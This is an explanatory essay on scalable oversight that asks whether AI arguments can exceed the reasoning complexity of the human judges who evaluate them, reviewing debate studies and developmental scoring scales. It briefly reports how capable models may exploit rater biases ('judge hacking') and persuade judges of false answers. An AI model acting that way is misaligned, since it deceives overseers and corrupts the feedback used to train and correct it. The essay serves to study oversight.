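# Measuring the gap in reasoning complexity between AI arguments and the people who judge them

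## What is the gap between an AI argument and its judge?

AI systems now write arguments on subjects they handle better than the people who must decide whether to accept the conclusions, and those people sometimes decide badly. Developmental psychologists have built scales that score how complexly a piece of reasoning is organised, whatever its subject. Such a scale might show when an argument is too complex for its reader, though readers can also misjudge arguments for reasons unrelated to complexity.

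In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people questions outside their expertise. One such question was whether United States policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or concentrated on exploratory research. (The market existed.) In one version of the experiment, Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, argued for the true answer in some runs and the false one in others. The participant could question the model and then had to choose an answer.

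### Why so much rests on the judge

Training current systems depends on verdicts like that one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. Where nothing else checks the answers, the ratings are the only evidence of whether they are correct. If raters approve a mistaken argument because it convinced them, training reinforces whatever produced it, and a capable model may learn to exploit the raters' biases, a failure Carro and colleagues discuss as "judge hacking". *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the difficulty as the need for a reliable reward signal even when supervisors are less capable than the system they supervise.

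*Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, require such methods to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning under review. The *judge* is the person or weaker model that decides whether the AI's answer is right.

In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and the judge decides between them. The hope is that each debater will pick out a flaw in the other's case, then a flaw in the other's defence of that point, until the dispute is small enough for a person to settle directly. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes this as zooming in. In *consultancy*, the comparison condition, a single system argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge questions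 it, as in the supersonic case. Outside the laboratory, consultancy is much more common than debate. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) that anyone who asks a chatbot for an answer and then wonders whether to believe it is acting as the judge in a consultancy.

All of these arrangements need a judge who is good enough, and the 2018 proposal left open whether people would be. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) draw two worries from this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. A lie may exceed the judge's "reasoning horizon", or the debate may grow too long to follow.

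### Knowledge, length and organisation

A judge may lack a fact. Suppose an AI system argues that a patient can safely take two medicines together, and the judge does not know that both thin the blood. The argument may be simple and only two sentences long, and a pharmacist could expose the error in one line. Non-experts face this problem with real medical advice. In MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 participants evaluated medical answers from doctors and a language model, and could not effectively tell the two apart. The harm is that they also placed too much trust in model answers that physicians had marked as inaccurate.

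What the judge doesn't know may be the largest part of the problem. In early theory of debate, the AI system's advantage was computing power, which let it solve a class of problems that the human could not. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the advantage probably lies less in computation than in the ability to learn facts about the world that people have not learned.

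An argument can also be too long for its judges to read. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, produced with Claude's help, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. A written version would run to about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), and would take 600 days to read at a hundred pages a day. The proof is no doubt complex too, but its length alone would have kept anyone from checking it by reading. Yet the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct within about a day. Experts had already vetted the short statement of the hypothesis, dozens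 of people compiled the code, and several independent checking programs confirmed that the code proves that statement.

The remaining source of failure is how the reasoning fits together. Suppose an AI system recommends drug A over drug B based on these invented figures. Drug A cured 9 of 10 mild cases and 30 of 90 severe ones. Drug B cured 72 of 90 mild cases and 2 of 10 severe ones. Overall, A cured 39 of 100 patients and B cured 74, so a judge who compares the totals will choose B. But A did better in both mild cases (90% against 80%) and severe ones (33% against 20%). Its total is lower only because doctors gave it mostly to severely ill patients. The judge has every fact, and the argument is short. To follow it, though, the judge must consider two comparisons that favor A together with a third that favors B, and see that all three result from a further relation, between how ill patients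 were and which drug they received.

Psychologists use *hierarchical complexity* to mean the number of times a piece of reasoning organises simpler elements into a higher-order whole, as opposed to the number of elements it has. The Riemann proof has an enormous number of elements, while the drug argument has very few and is difficult only because of how they are arranged.

Graeme Halford and colleagues at the University of Queensland demonstrated a related difficulty in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They asked 30 academics to interpret graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the values of others. They chose this task because a solver has to consider all the variables together and has little scope for splitting the problem up. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions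 the participants did no better than chance. At four variables, some made remarks such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back" (University of Queensland, 2005). Halford had earlier described the same trouble at work, where a person typically has all the knowledge and skill a task needs but can't integrate everything a single decision requires (University of Queensland, 1998). His experiment measured how many variables a person can relate at one moment, a limit that most people seem to share, whereas a developmental scale ranks people by forms of reasoning that only some have built up.

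The three sources of failure often occur together. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) lists expertise, attention and cognitive capacity as separate resources that checking AI output can exhaust, and a long technical report may exhaust all three. Even the drug example does not fully separate knowledge from organisation. Someone who has taken a statistics course will probably recognise the pattern, so teaching can supply organisation as well as facts, and a researcher has to hold knowledge constant before blaming organisation for a wrong verdict. Judges also err through prejudice, or because a debater has framed true evidence in a slanted way, and a measure of complexity will not detect either cause.

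The causes are still worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies. A quotation from a reliable source can supply a missing fact. Random checks can help when an argument is too long to check in full. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a conference organiser tests one randomly chosen requirement out of the J that a schedule must meet. The test catches a faulty schedule with probability at least 1/J, and the organiser can repeat it. Neither remedy does much for the judge of the two drugs, who could check all four fractions, find each correct, and still choose drug B.

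### The complexity gap and its assumptions

Only this last kind of failure is a matter of complexity in the sense that concerns developmental psychologists. A *developmental scale* is an ordered set of levels, derived from how human reasoning changes with age and learning. A *level* is the position that such a scale gives to one performance: an essay, an interview, an argument. The *complexity gap* is then

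complexity gap = level of the argument − level of the judge,

with both levels on the same scale. If the argument scores 4.5 and the judge 3.5, the gap is 1. A gap of zero means that the two match, and a negative gap means that the judge reasons at a higher level than the argument requires. Subtraction takes for granted that a step means the same thing everywhere on the scale. If the levels are only an order, like places in a race, the sign of the gap has a meaning and its size may not.

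The definition assumes that arguments can be scored. Psychologists designed these scales for human reasoning, usually in interviews or written answers to set problems. Scoring no longer requires a person to read every text. Lectica, the organisation behind one of the scales, uses a computer program under human oversight. It is harder to establish whether a score means the same thing when an AI wrote the text.

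It also assumes that judges can be scored on the same scale. A judge in a debate experiment may give only a choice and a confidence rating, which leaves no reasoning to score. Researchers would have to collect a sample of reasoning from each judge separately, and that can take a lot of time and skilled labour. The standard interview for Robert Kegan's stages, a well-known developmental scheme, takes 60 to 90 minutes and requires a certified coder. The sample also captures how people reason when they produce an argument, whereas judges evaluate arguments produced by someone else. Zhang and colleagues cite psychological work according to which people are better at assessing other people's arguments than at scrutinising their own. If so, the level scored from a judge's own writing may understate how complex an argument the judge can follow.

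The most important assumption is that a positive gap predicts worse judgment. Theorists sometimes build a similar assumption into their models. Jiang and colleagues, for instance, take as a premise that when two AI systems disagree, a judge's chance of picking the right answer never falls as the judge's capability rises, and is 50% when that capability is zero. Their "capability" is a single number that covers knowledge and everything else. The complexity gap is worth measuring only if it predicts errors that the judge's knowledge and the argument's length do not already predict. An argument may score above its judge and still be easy to assess, for example because its conclusion is plainly false.

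### Reliability, validity and kappa

Any such measure must be both reliable and valid. *Reliability* is how closely repeated scorings, or different scorers, agree. *Validity* is how well a score measures what its makers say it measures and supports the way people use it. A reliable measure may not be valid. Two scorers who rated complexity by counting long words would agree almost perfectly on every text, even though long words don't show how complex the reasoning is.

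*Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports reliability and validity separately. For reliability, models from five families scored the complexity of written decision scenarios, and their agreement was 0.997 on an index where 1 is perfect. For validity, the study compared the scores with the tier of complexity intended for each scenario, and tier accounted for 58.7% of the variation. The validity result is respectable, but it shows only that the scores reflect the designers' intentions, not that people find the high-scoring scenarios harder to decide.

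When scorers sort texts into levels, researchers usually express their agreement as *kappa*, which removes the agreement that luck alone would produce. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* gives the formula for two scorers:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the proportion of cases on which the scorers agree, and Pe is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two scorers each read 100 arguments and each put 70 at level 4 and 30 at level 3. They agree on 80 arguments, 60 at level 4 and 20 at level 3. If they had assigned labels at random in the same proportions, both would have chosen level 4 on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the arguments and level 3 on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, for 58% agreement by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

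The correction matters most when nearly all the scores fall at the same level. If each scorer had put 95 of the 100 arguments at level 4 and they had agreed on 90, all of them at level 4, kappa would be slightly below zero. By a common convention, values from 0.21 to 0.40 count as "fair", from 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate" and from 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures* sets out this convention and acknowledges that the boundaries are arbitrary. Two common variants are Fleiss' kappa, which handles more than two scorers, and weighted kappa, which treats small disagreements as less serious than large ones. Weighting suits an ordered scale but makes the values hard to compare with those of unweighted kappa.

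Agreement between raters can be modest in practice. In *Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs* (Xiao, Noh and Gonzalez-Franco, 2026), three raters with basic training assigned Kegan stages to the written answers of 83 people. Fleiss' kappa was 0.31. All three raters agreed on 23 of the 83, and on 8 they gave three different stages. The gap is a difference between two scores, so it contains the error of both. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of half a stage, the error of the gap has a standard deviation of about 0.7 of a stage.

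### Has anyone measured the gap?

As of December 2026, no published study seems to score both an AI system's arguments and the people judging them on one developmental scale. Debate researchers do measure a gap between AI systems and judges, but in general ability. Carro and colleagues use benchmark rankings for this and acknowledge their limits. They told each debater to keep to 100 words a turn for three turns, which makes a whole debate about 600 words, so length is unlikely to explain the judges' mistakes. A benchmark ranking cannot show whether those mistakes came from missing knowledge, prior belief or the organisation of the arguments.

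*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compares the moral explanations that models give with the known distribution of Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development in the human population. This compares models with people in general, but measuring a gap requires the level of a particular judge. Xiao and colleagues come closest to measuring this gap. They had 83 people and 29 language models complete the same 20 unfinished sentences, such as "When a promise is broken...", and had the answers rated for Kegan stage. The 18 most advanced models averaged 3.97. The people averaged 3.62 when human raters scored them and 3.44 when language models did. The difference is about a third to half a stage, but it is not a complexity gap in the sense defined above, because the answers were not arguments, a model rated the models, and none of the 83 people had to decide whether anything a model wrote was true.

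## How does a developmental scale give an argument a level?

Nobody can subtract a judge's level from an argument's without a rule for assigning levels. The most explicit rule on offer is the Model of Hierarchical Complexity, which Michael Commons and Francis Richards began to develop in the early 1980s. It starts from the task and not the person. Adding two numbers is a task, and so is explaining why a broken promise is unfair. Each has an *order* of hierarchical complexity, which depends on what the task requires, whoever attempts it. A person's stage is the highest order among the tasks that the person completes. Commons, Miller and colleagues (2005), in *Hierarchical Complexity Scoring System (HCSS)*, write this as

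stage(S, T) = max { h(A) : A is in T and S completes A successfully }

where S is the person, T is the collection of tasks the person tried, and h(A) is the order of task A. The formula suits the complexity gap because it puts tasks and people on one list of numbers.

### What makes one order higher than another

An action belongs to a higher order if it meets three conditions. Its definition must refer to actions of the next lower order. It must organise those actions. The organisation must also be non-arbitrary, which means it achieves something that the lower actions cannot achieve by themselves.

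The manual gives the example 3 × (4 + 1). A child who can add and multiply may still not know how to combine the two operations here. The rule is that the 3 multiplies both the 4 and the 1, which gives 12 + 3 = 15. This rule can't be stated without mentioning addition and multiplication, so it meets the first condition, and it arranges them, so it meets the second. The arrangement also matters, because a child who multiplies 3 by 4 and then adds 1 will get 13. Using the rule is therefore one order above adding or multiplying alone. However, the answer 15 does not prove that a child used the rule, because adding 5 three times also gives 15.

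If the child adds 4 and 1, then 3 more, then 6 more, and so on for a hundred additions, the work takes longer and a slip is more likely. The order stays the same, because each addition is the same kind of action and no further action organises them. Commons and colleagues call this kind of growth horizontal complexity and measure it in bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to settle something. Finding out how one tossed coin landed takes one bit, and a hundred coins take a hundred. The length of the Riemann proof is horizontal complexity, while the proof's order would depend on how its lines fit together.

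Commons and colleagues describe the orders as analytic truths, which hold whatever anyone observes. That may be so for arithmetic, but with a written argument, the scorer must first infer which task the writer was attempting, according to the manual, and then decide whether the arrangement of the argument's parts is arbitrary. Both steps require judgment, even though the orders are defined mathematically.

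### The orders and the Lectical levels

The manual lists fifteen orders, from 0 to 14. Order 0 is machine arithmetic on zeros and ones. Orders 1 to 5 belong mostly to infancy and early childhood: seeing or touching, reaching and grasping, forming a concept, using single words, and putting words into short sentences. From order 6 up, there is enough speech to score, and the manual illustrates the orders with remarks about running water.

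| Order | Name | Example, adapted from Commons and colleagues | Lectical level with the same number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Preoperational | The water is filling the bathtub. | Single representations |
| 7 | Primary | The water is filling the tub so that I can have a bath. | Representational mappings |
| 8 | Concrete | My parents like it when I fill the tub myself, and then they buy me clothes more willingly. | Representational systems |
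| 9 | Abstract | Water can run quickly or slowly. | Single abstractions |
| 10 | Formal | Turning the tap changes the size of the opening, and that controls the flow. | Abstract mappings |
| 11 | Systematic | The flow depends on the pressure, the tap opening and the narrowest pipe together. | Abstract systems |
| 12 | Metasystematic | The laws of smooth water flow and of electric current have the same form. | Single principles |
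| 13 | Paradigmatic | Many such comparisons of systems belong to one branch of mechanics. | Principles mappings |
| 14 | Cross-paradigmatic | Mathematics and physical experiment together produce classical mechanics. | None |

According to the manual, few people perform above the formal order, and so few reach order 14 that the manual's only examples of it come from history.

The last column of the table is based on the work of Kurt Fischer, a developmental psychologist who described a sequence of skill levels in 1980. Theo Dawson, the founder of Lectica, later refined the verbal part of Fischer's sequence into the Lectical scale. In "Layers of Structure", a 2001 article in the Genetic Epistemologist, Dawson notes that orders 0 to 12 match Fischer's levels by definition, which is why the numbers in the table agree. But later versions of Commons's model insert an extra order near the bottom,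 so the abstract order becomes 10 and the metasystematic order 13. A researcher who took the argument's score from a recent version and the judge's from the Lectical scale would find a one-level gap when both were at the same level.

Fischer's scheme also explains why a scorer has to assess both the concepts in a text and its logic. Lectica illustrates the concepts with answers to a dilemma about a boy called Joe, whose father promised that he could go to camp if he saved enough money, and then asked him for the money. At level 8, a child can talk about Joe trusting his father in this particular case. At level 9, trustworthiness becomes a quality that any person might have, consisting of things like keeping secrets and telling the truth. At level 10, trust can be the basis of a relationship. At level 12, mutual trust is a principle that explains why people have contracts and promises.

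The same three logical forms repeat with each new kind of concept. A speaker first attaches one property to one concept, then links two or more concepts along a single line, then relates several aspects of several concepts at once. "If you don't obey your father, he'll be angry" links two things along a line at level 7. "Joe has a right to go, because his father set a condition and Joe met it" has the same logical form but is at level 10, because it links abstractions such as rights and commitments instead of concrete things like an angry father. A scorer therefore has to look at the concepts as well as words like "if" and "because", which alone wouldn't distinguish a five-year-old's argument from an adult's.

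Both systems subdivide their levels. Lectica divides each level into quarters, called phases, and reports four-digit scores, so 1160 falls in phase 11c. Commons and colleagues add fifths of an order to mark steps in the transition to the next order. Someone who sees two systems of ideas and alternates between them without connecting them scores 11.6. That score identifies a particular kind of half-finished reasoning, whereas Lectica's similar-looking 1160 is a position on a continuous scale. Commons and colleagues also hold that whole orders are equally far apart, which must be true for subtracting them to be meaningful. The three conditions establish only the ranking of the orders, so the claim of equal distances rests on statistical scaling.

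### One conclusion at four orders

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to adopt an AI triage tool, a program that ranks emergency patients by how urgently they need a doctor. The four arguments that follow are invented, together with their facts, and all recommend the tool. The simplest might run:

> The hospital should adopt the tool. It is accurate and modern. All good hospitals care about safety, and nobody likes a long wait.

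This is an argument at the abstract order, 9. Accuracy, safety and waiting time are variables, general qualities that can be higher or lower. At the concrete order, the speaker would have described what happened to one patient on one evening. "All" and "nobody" are also typical of the abstract order, because people begin to make claims about whole categories there. But the speaker only lists the variables, without explaining whether or how a more accurate tool makes anyone safer. Commons and colleagues give a template for writing one story at several orders, and in its notation this argument contains v1, v2 and v3 with no relation between them.

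> The sooner a very sick patient sees a doctor, the better the chance of survival. In last year's trial, the sickest patients saw a doctor sooner when the tool set the order. The hospital should therefore adopt the tool.

Here the speaker gives evidence that one variable, the wait, affects another, survival. In the template, this relation has the form v1 R v2. It belongs to the formal order, 10, where reasoning is logical and linear. The speaker could extend the argument into a chain of five links: the tool reads vital signs faster, so nurses finish their assessments earlier, so the queue moves, so the sickest patients see a doctor sooner, so more of them survive. The argument would still be at order 10, because each link only leads to the next and the speaker doesn't explain how one link changes another.

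> The tool catches more of the sickest patients, and early treatment saves some of them. It also raises more false alarms, and each one takes a doctor away from another patient. Which effect is larger depends on staffing. If there are doctors to spare, a false alarm does little harm, but in a crowded department false alarms may cause more deaths than the tool prevents. This hospital has doctors to spare at almost all hours, so it should adopt the tool.

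The argument now contains two opposing relations, and another variable, staffing, determines how they balance. Together these form a system, which puts the argument at the systematic order, 11. Without the sentences about staffing, it would only list one advantage and one drawback. The manual gives a comparable list a score of 10.8, meaning formal reasoning on its way to the systematic order. In that example, a speaker names several things a couple must do to build intimacy but doesn't explain how they fit together. The two-drug case has the same structure as the staffing argument, with the severity of the illness in place of staffing.

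> Doctors judge a triage tool by its results across all patients, where detection, false alarms and staffing together determine how many die. The standard in the hospital's complaints procedure is what each patient is owed: a nurse who can give reasons, a right to object, and a remedy for mistakes. The two standards can conflict, since a tool may save lives overall while leaving nobody able to explain why one patient waited. But both require that mistakes come to light and change later decisions. If nurses can overrule the tool, and the hospital uses their reasons to correct it, the tool meets that shared requirement. The hospital should adopt it on those terms.

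This speaker describes two systems, one for achieving good results and one for answering to individuals. The speaker compares them as wholes, finds a property that both require, and derives the recommendation from it. This reasoning puts the argument at order 12, the metasystematic order. If the speaker had stopped after saying that the two systems can conflict, a scorer would probably have recorded 11.6. In one of the manual's examples, a speaker receives that score for alternating between education as career training and education as the enjoyment of books without bringing the two together.

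The last two orders can be hard to tell apart because the manual describes them in similar terms. The template writes the metasystematic order as (v1 R1 v2) R3 (v3 R2 v4), a relation between two relations. But a table elsewhere in the manual describes the *systematic* order as relations among relationships among variables, and the staffing argument has that structure. A scorer who applied the template literally could give that argument a 12. The scores above follow the scoring instructions, which are stricter because they build a system out of formal statements and a metasystem only out of two or more systems. Two careful scorers could still differ by a whole order without either misreading the text.

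The four arguments also get longer as their level rises. A writer can easily pad a formal argument, but would struggle to describe and compare two systems in twenty words. Any test of the complexity gap will have to control for length so that it isn't mistaken for complexity.

### How a trained scorer works

A scorer who follows Commons and colleagues divides a complete transcript into numbered statements, then identifies which ones the speaker combines. Two abstract statements may form one formal statement, two formal statements may form a system, and two systems may form a metasystem. The score is the order of the highest combination. An average would rate complex arguments too low, because they all contain simple parts. For example, the systematic argument depends on the simple statement "This hospital has doctors to spare."

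A statement needs both a conclusion and a justification to be scored. "The hospital should adopt the tool" has no order by itself because it gives no justification. Commons and colleagues require both because people sometimes adopt a conclusion that comes from more complex reasoning than they can give for it, so a conclusion alone is poor evidence of how a person thinks.

The scorer also has to decide whether the speaker succeeded. The manual borrows four terms from signal detection theory. Affirming something correct is a hit, and affirming something incorrect is a false alarm; rejecting something incorrect is a correct rejection, and rejecting something correct is a miss. "Correct" here means correct by the criteria of the order at which the speaker is reasoning. In the manual's worked examples, the scorer judges whether speakers coordinated their ideas and does not check their facts. If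 the trial in the formal argument never took place, the argument would presumably still score 10. This matters a good deal for supervising AI, because a system arguing for a false answer can earn as high a level as one arguing for the truth.

In Dawson's study in the Genetic Epistemologist, eight expert scorers thought aloud while they rated interview passages. Six had trained on the Hierarchical Complexity Scoring System, and two on older systems for moral reasoning and for ideas about the good life. In one passage, a man said life would be "richer" with education because "your mind would be open to a lot more things".

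One of the six first took "richer" to mean having more money, which would have been a concrete notion. She then noticed that the man connected it with an open mind, so it had to be at least abstract. Next she found two variables in a logical relation, since the man said that education opens the mind and that an open mind makes for a richer life. That made the passage formal. To check whether it was higher, she looked for a social perspective or any viewpoint but the man's own, found neither, and settled on formal. All eight scorers rated the passage formal, though some reasoned differently. One of the two with the older training relied on the man's view of education as adding things to life rather than transforming it.

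Dawson sorts such reasons into three layers. The first is the particular concepts in a passage, such as care. The second, which Dawson calls surface structure, is something more general that the concepts reveal, such as whose perspective the speaker takes. The third, core structure, is how abstract the concepts are and how the speaker relates them to one another. The woman in the example used all three. Some of the most experienced scorers had grown "lazy", in Dawson's word, and relied on surface features that usually accompany a given order.

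The score does not depend on which subject a text discusses, but the scorer has to understand the text to find its structure. For example, the scorer has to know what "richer" means before counting it as a variable. To score an AI system's argument about protein folding, a scorer would need to know enough biology to tell a real connection from a superficial one, and be able to hold the whole argument in mind. An argument that is too complex for its judge may also be too complex for the scorer.

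### Scales tied to one kind of content

Most developmental scales are less general. Lawrence Kohlberg's covers moral reasoning. In his best-known dilemma, a man named Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug he can't afford that might save his dying wife. Kohlberg distinguished six stages, and his scoring manual covers five. The stages begin with a preoccupation with punishment and self-interest, move to loyalty to other people and the social order, and end with principles for judging a society's laws. To score an interview about such dilemmas, the scorer matches each judgment and its justification to the closest sample judgment in the manual, which groups the samples by issues such as life, law and contract.

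The structural part of Kohlberg's scheme is the perspective a person takes, which can be that of one individual, a relationship, a whole society, or someone asking what any society should respect. The sample judgments are largely content. One rater in Dawson's study placed a passage about Heinz below the systematic order because the speaker focused on character, whereas someone at the higher stage would have focused on what was right. That difference is in which moral ideas the speaker favoured, not in how the reasoning was organised, though the two kinds of difference might occur together.

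Dawson and a colleague scored 219 of Kohlberg's sample judgments for hierarchical complexity to test how closely it corresponds to his stages. The correspondence was good from the middle stages upwards. At the lower stages, 23% of the stage 1 judgments were concrete instead of primary, as expected for that stage, and 24% of the stage 2 judgments were abstract instead of concrete. Dawson suspects that the boys whose interviews supplied the material were too old. The youngest was ten, an age at which children are already beginning to use abstractions.

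Robert Kegan's stages concern the self, and they distinguish what people can examine from what they are too immersed in to examine. Two doctors might both worry that their colleagues will disapprove of the triage tool. One can't think about the tool apart from that disapproval, which would be typical of Kegan's third stage. The other weighs the disapproval against her own standards, as people do at the fourth. In the Subject-Object Interview, the standard method of assessment, the interviewer hands over cards bearing words such as "angry", "success" and "torn", asks for recent experiences that fit them, and keeps asking why each one mattered until the limit of what the person can examine is clear. The experiences are content, and the score depends only on where that limit lies. But the method requires a speaker who can answer follow-up questions and talk about their own life, which a written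 case for a triage tool doesn't provide.

Sentence-completion tests are quicker. A person finishes a fixed set of sentence openings, as in the study by Xiao and colleagues, and a scorer typically compares the endings with examples in a manual. The best-established one is Jane Loevinger's, which measures what she called ego development. Commons and colleagues object that its scoring is reliable only for the openings in its manual, because nobody has spelled out the logic that leads from one stage to the next. The format also leaves little room for complex reasoning. Someone who can coordinate two systems of ideas will seldom do so when finishing a sentence that begins "When a promise is broken...", so the scorer has to infer the structure of the person's reasoning from a fragment that mostly shows its content.

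Scoring judges on whichever of these scales is convenient and then converting the scores is unreliable, because the conversion tables disagree. Commons and colleagues place Kohlberg's stage 3 at the abstract order and Dawson places it at the formal order, so a judge at that stage would be a 9 or a 10 depending on the table. That difference of one order is as large as many of the gaps a researcher might hope to find. Kegan's stages are also hard to convert, because half a stage does not have a fixed size in orders of complexity. In the manual's table, his stage 3 corresponds to the abstract order, stage 4 to the systematic and stage 5 to the metasystematic, so the step from 3 to 4 spans two orders and the step from 4 to 5 only one.

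*Integrative complexity* can be scored on any subject but measures something narrower. Psychologists have used it mostly on speeches, letters and other documents, and have treated the score as a property of the passage that can change with the writer's circumstances. The scale has seven levels. A passage scores 1 if it recognises only one way of looking at a matter, 3 if it recognises at least two perspectives or dimensions (*differentiation*), 5 if it also connects them (*integration*), and 7 if it also gives an overarching principle that explains how the connections work. Even scores are for passages that fall between these levels. Scorers ignore which perspectives the writer considers and which one the writer favours.

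By these rules the abstract and formal arguments for the triage tool would both score about 1, since neither mentions that another view is possible. The systematic argument would score about 5 because it includes an advantage and a drawback and explains how they interact, and the metasystematic argument would score 6 or 7. Integrative complexity separates the upper two orders from the lower two but does not distinguish an argument that relates its variables from one that only lists them. It would also give a low score to a mathematical proof that built one structure on top of another without mentioning an alternative view. As a measure of whether a judge can follow an argument, it mainly covers the difficulty of weighing perspectives.

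### Scoring by computer

Expert scorers are scarce and slow, so researchers have looked for ways to replace them. Dempsey recounts in *The Lectical Scale* that Dawson published exploratory work on computer scoring in 2004 and piloted it under the name Lexical Abstraction Assessment System (LAAS). Dawson and the psychometrician Mark Wilson built the system on *discriminant analysis*, a statistical method for sorting cases into known groups. The analysis starts with texts that human scorers have already placed at a level, and counts the vocabulary in each text that is typical of each order of abstraction. It then finds the mixture of vocabulary that best separates the levels. The program assigns a new text to the level whose typical mixture is closest to its own.

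"Nearest" takes account of how much each count normally varies. In a simplified version with two counts, the squared distance from a text to a level is

D² = (x₁ − m₁)² / s₁² + (x₂ − m₂)² / s₂²

where x₁ and x₂ are the text's counts, m₁ and m₂ are the averages for that level, and s₁ and s₂ measure the usual spread of each count within a level. Suppose that in texts at level 10, on average, 8% of the words are typical of level 10 and 1% are typical of level 11, and that in texts at level 11 the averages are 12% and 3%. The first count has a spread of 4 percentage points and the second of only 0.5. A new text has 8.5% and 2.6%. Its first count looks like level 10, but D² is about 10.3 for level 10 and 1.4 for level 11, so the program chooses level 11. Words typical of level 11 are rare and their share is steady, and a small excess of them counts for a lot. (The figures are invented, and the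 full method also allows for counts that rise and fall together.)

There is a theoretical case for measuring structure by counting words. Dawson argues in the Genetic Epistemologist that at each new order, people summarise in a single concept what they could previously express only as a combination of ideas, and the concept usually has a name. "Trustworthiness", for example, combines several observations about secrets, promises and truth-telling, so someone who uses the word properly has probably done the combining. But the word is evidence of the person's past thinking, not of how the argument on the page is structured. A program that only counted words would give the metasystematic argument the same score if its sentences were shuffled into random order.

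Lectica now uses a more elaborate program, the Computerized Lectical Assessment System, or CLAS. It depends on a dictionary of words and short phrases, each of which Lectica's analysts have assigned to a phase, a quarter of a level. More than 5,000 entries have to do with evidence in some way. Lectica describes how the meaning of "evidence" itself develops:

- At phase 9b, evidence is something that a person knows to be true.
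- At 9c it is good information from what people have seen or proved, much the same as a fact.
- At 9d it is a set of more or less proven facts that can persuade others.
- At 10a it is information from good research that can support an argument.
- At 10b it comes from several kinds of research and sources, and one has to evaluate it before using it.

The whole sequence covers a single level, so the divisions are fine. The program cannot directly determine which of these five meanings a writer had in mind. Analysts place each entry at the lowest level where its simplest meaning would be useful, so the word "evidence" alone reveals little about a sophisticated writer. Longer entries such as "evidence-based" are more informative. The program calculates a score from how all the entries it recognises in a text are distributed across the phases.

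Lectica's *Measurement* compares the scale to a thermometer, which works on any substance. The comparison fits the scale better than the dictionary, because CLAS responds to words that usually accompany a certain complexity of thought, while a thermometer responds to heat itself. Those words also have to be collected again for each new subject. In its account of the levels, Lectica cautions that typical phrases are not evidence that a text has reached a level, and that one must see the structure of the larger argument around them. A distribution of dictionary entries reflects that structure only indirectly. This may work well enough for people, who generally acquire words and reasoning together. But a language model has learned its vocabulary from people's finished prose, so the assumption that vocabulary reflects reasoning needs to be tested separately on machine text.

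AutoIC, which Lucian Conway and colleagues introduced in 2014, measures integrative complexity in a similar way. It also uses a dictionary, made up of words and phrases that tend to appear where writers distinguish or connect perspectives, such as "on the other hand" and "depends on". Entries count toward the score according to how likely they are to signal that a writer is actually doing this. The program does not check whether a writer who uses "on the other hand" has presented two perspectives. An essay that mentioned objections in every paragraph but never answered them could score fairly high.

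Later programs for integrative complexity have used machine learning. Researchers supply many passages with human scores, and the program finds features that predict those scores, so nobody has to write out a list of phrases. These features may include combinations that no dictionary maker would think of, but also the length of a passage, its topic, or the habits of a particular set of human scorers. When a score looks odd, users have no simple list to inspect.

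The newest method is to give a language model the definitions of the levels, perhaps with some scored examples, and ask it to rate a text. Unlike a program that counts words, the model receives the sentences in order and can respond to the relations between them. It could identify staffing as the variable that connects the parts of the third hospital argument. But nobody has specified which features of the text determine its rating. Rewording the instructions or using a new version of the model may change the score, and the model's explanation of a rating may not describe how it produced that rating.

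Such a rating would be easier to check if the model followed the steps of a human scorer. It would list the statements in the argument, name the relations it finds among them, and quote the sentence that supposedly coordinates those relations. A person could then decide whether the sentence does coordinate them. This is less work than scoring the whole text, but the person still has to understand the sentence.

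## How reliable are the scores, and do they measure complexity?

Lectica's *Validity & Reliability* gives the margin of error on Lectica's scores as a fifth to a quarter of a level. That would be precise enough to separate an argument at 12.0 from a judge at 11.0, and perhaps an argument at 11.5 from the same judge. Like most of the evidence about the scale, this estimate comes from the people who built it.

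### How closely scorers agree

Part of the case for that margin is internal consistency, which is how well the separately scored parts of one assessment agree. According to Dawson, in *The LAS*, analysts make at least five scoring decisions about each assessment. Lectica summarises their agreement with an index similar to Cronbach's alpha. If k decisions have an average correlation of r with one another, then

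α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Lectica says it has kept alpha at 0.95 or above since 2009. For five decisions, an alpha of 0.95 means an average correlation of about 0.79. In Lectica's table of five tests, alpha ranges from 0.894 to 0.988, with one test below 0.95. If the same analyst makes all five decisions, alpha may be high because the analyst's overall impression of the writer influences each one.

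Agreement between different analysts avoids this problem. Lectica reports that 85% of paired scores fall within a fifth of a level of each other. The standard was a third of a level in the early studies and a quarter in 2007. Dawson writes that at least two certified analysts score about 20% of all assessments, and that if agreement drops below the standard, they review the scoring and reconcile their larger differences. The 85% figure therefore measures agreement among trained colleagues whose scoring is regularly corrected, and an outsider working from a manual might do worse.

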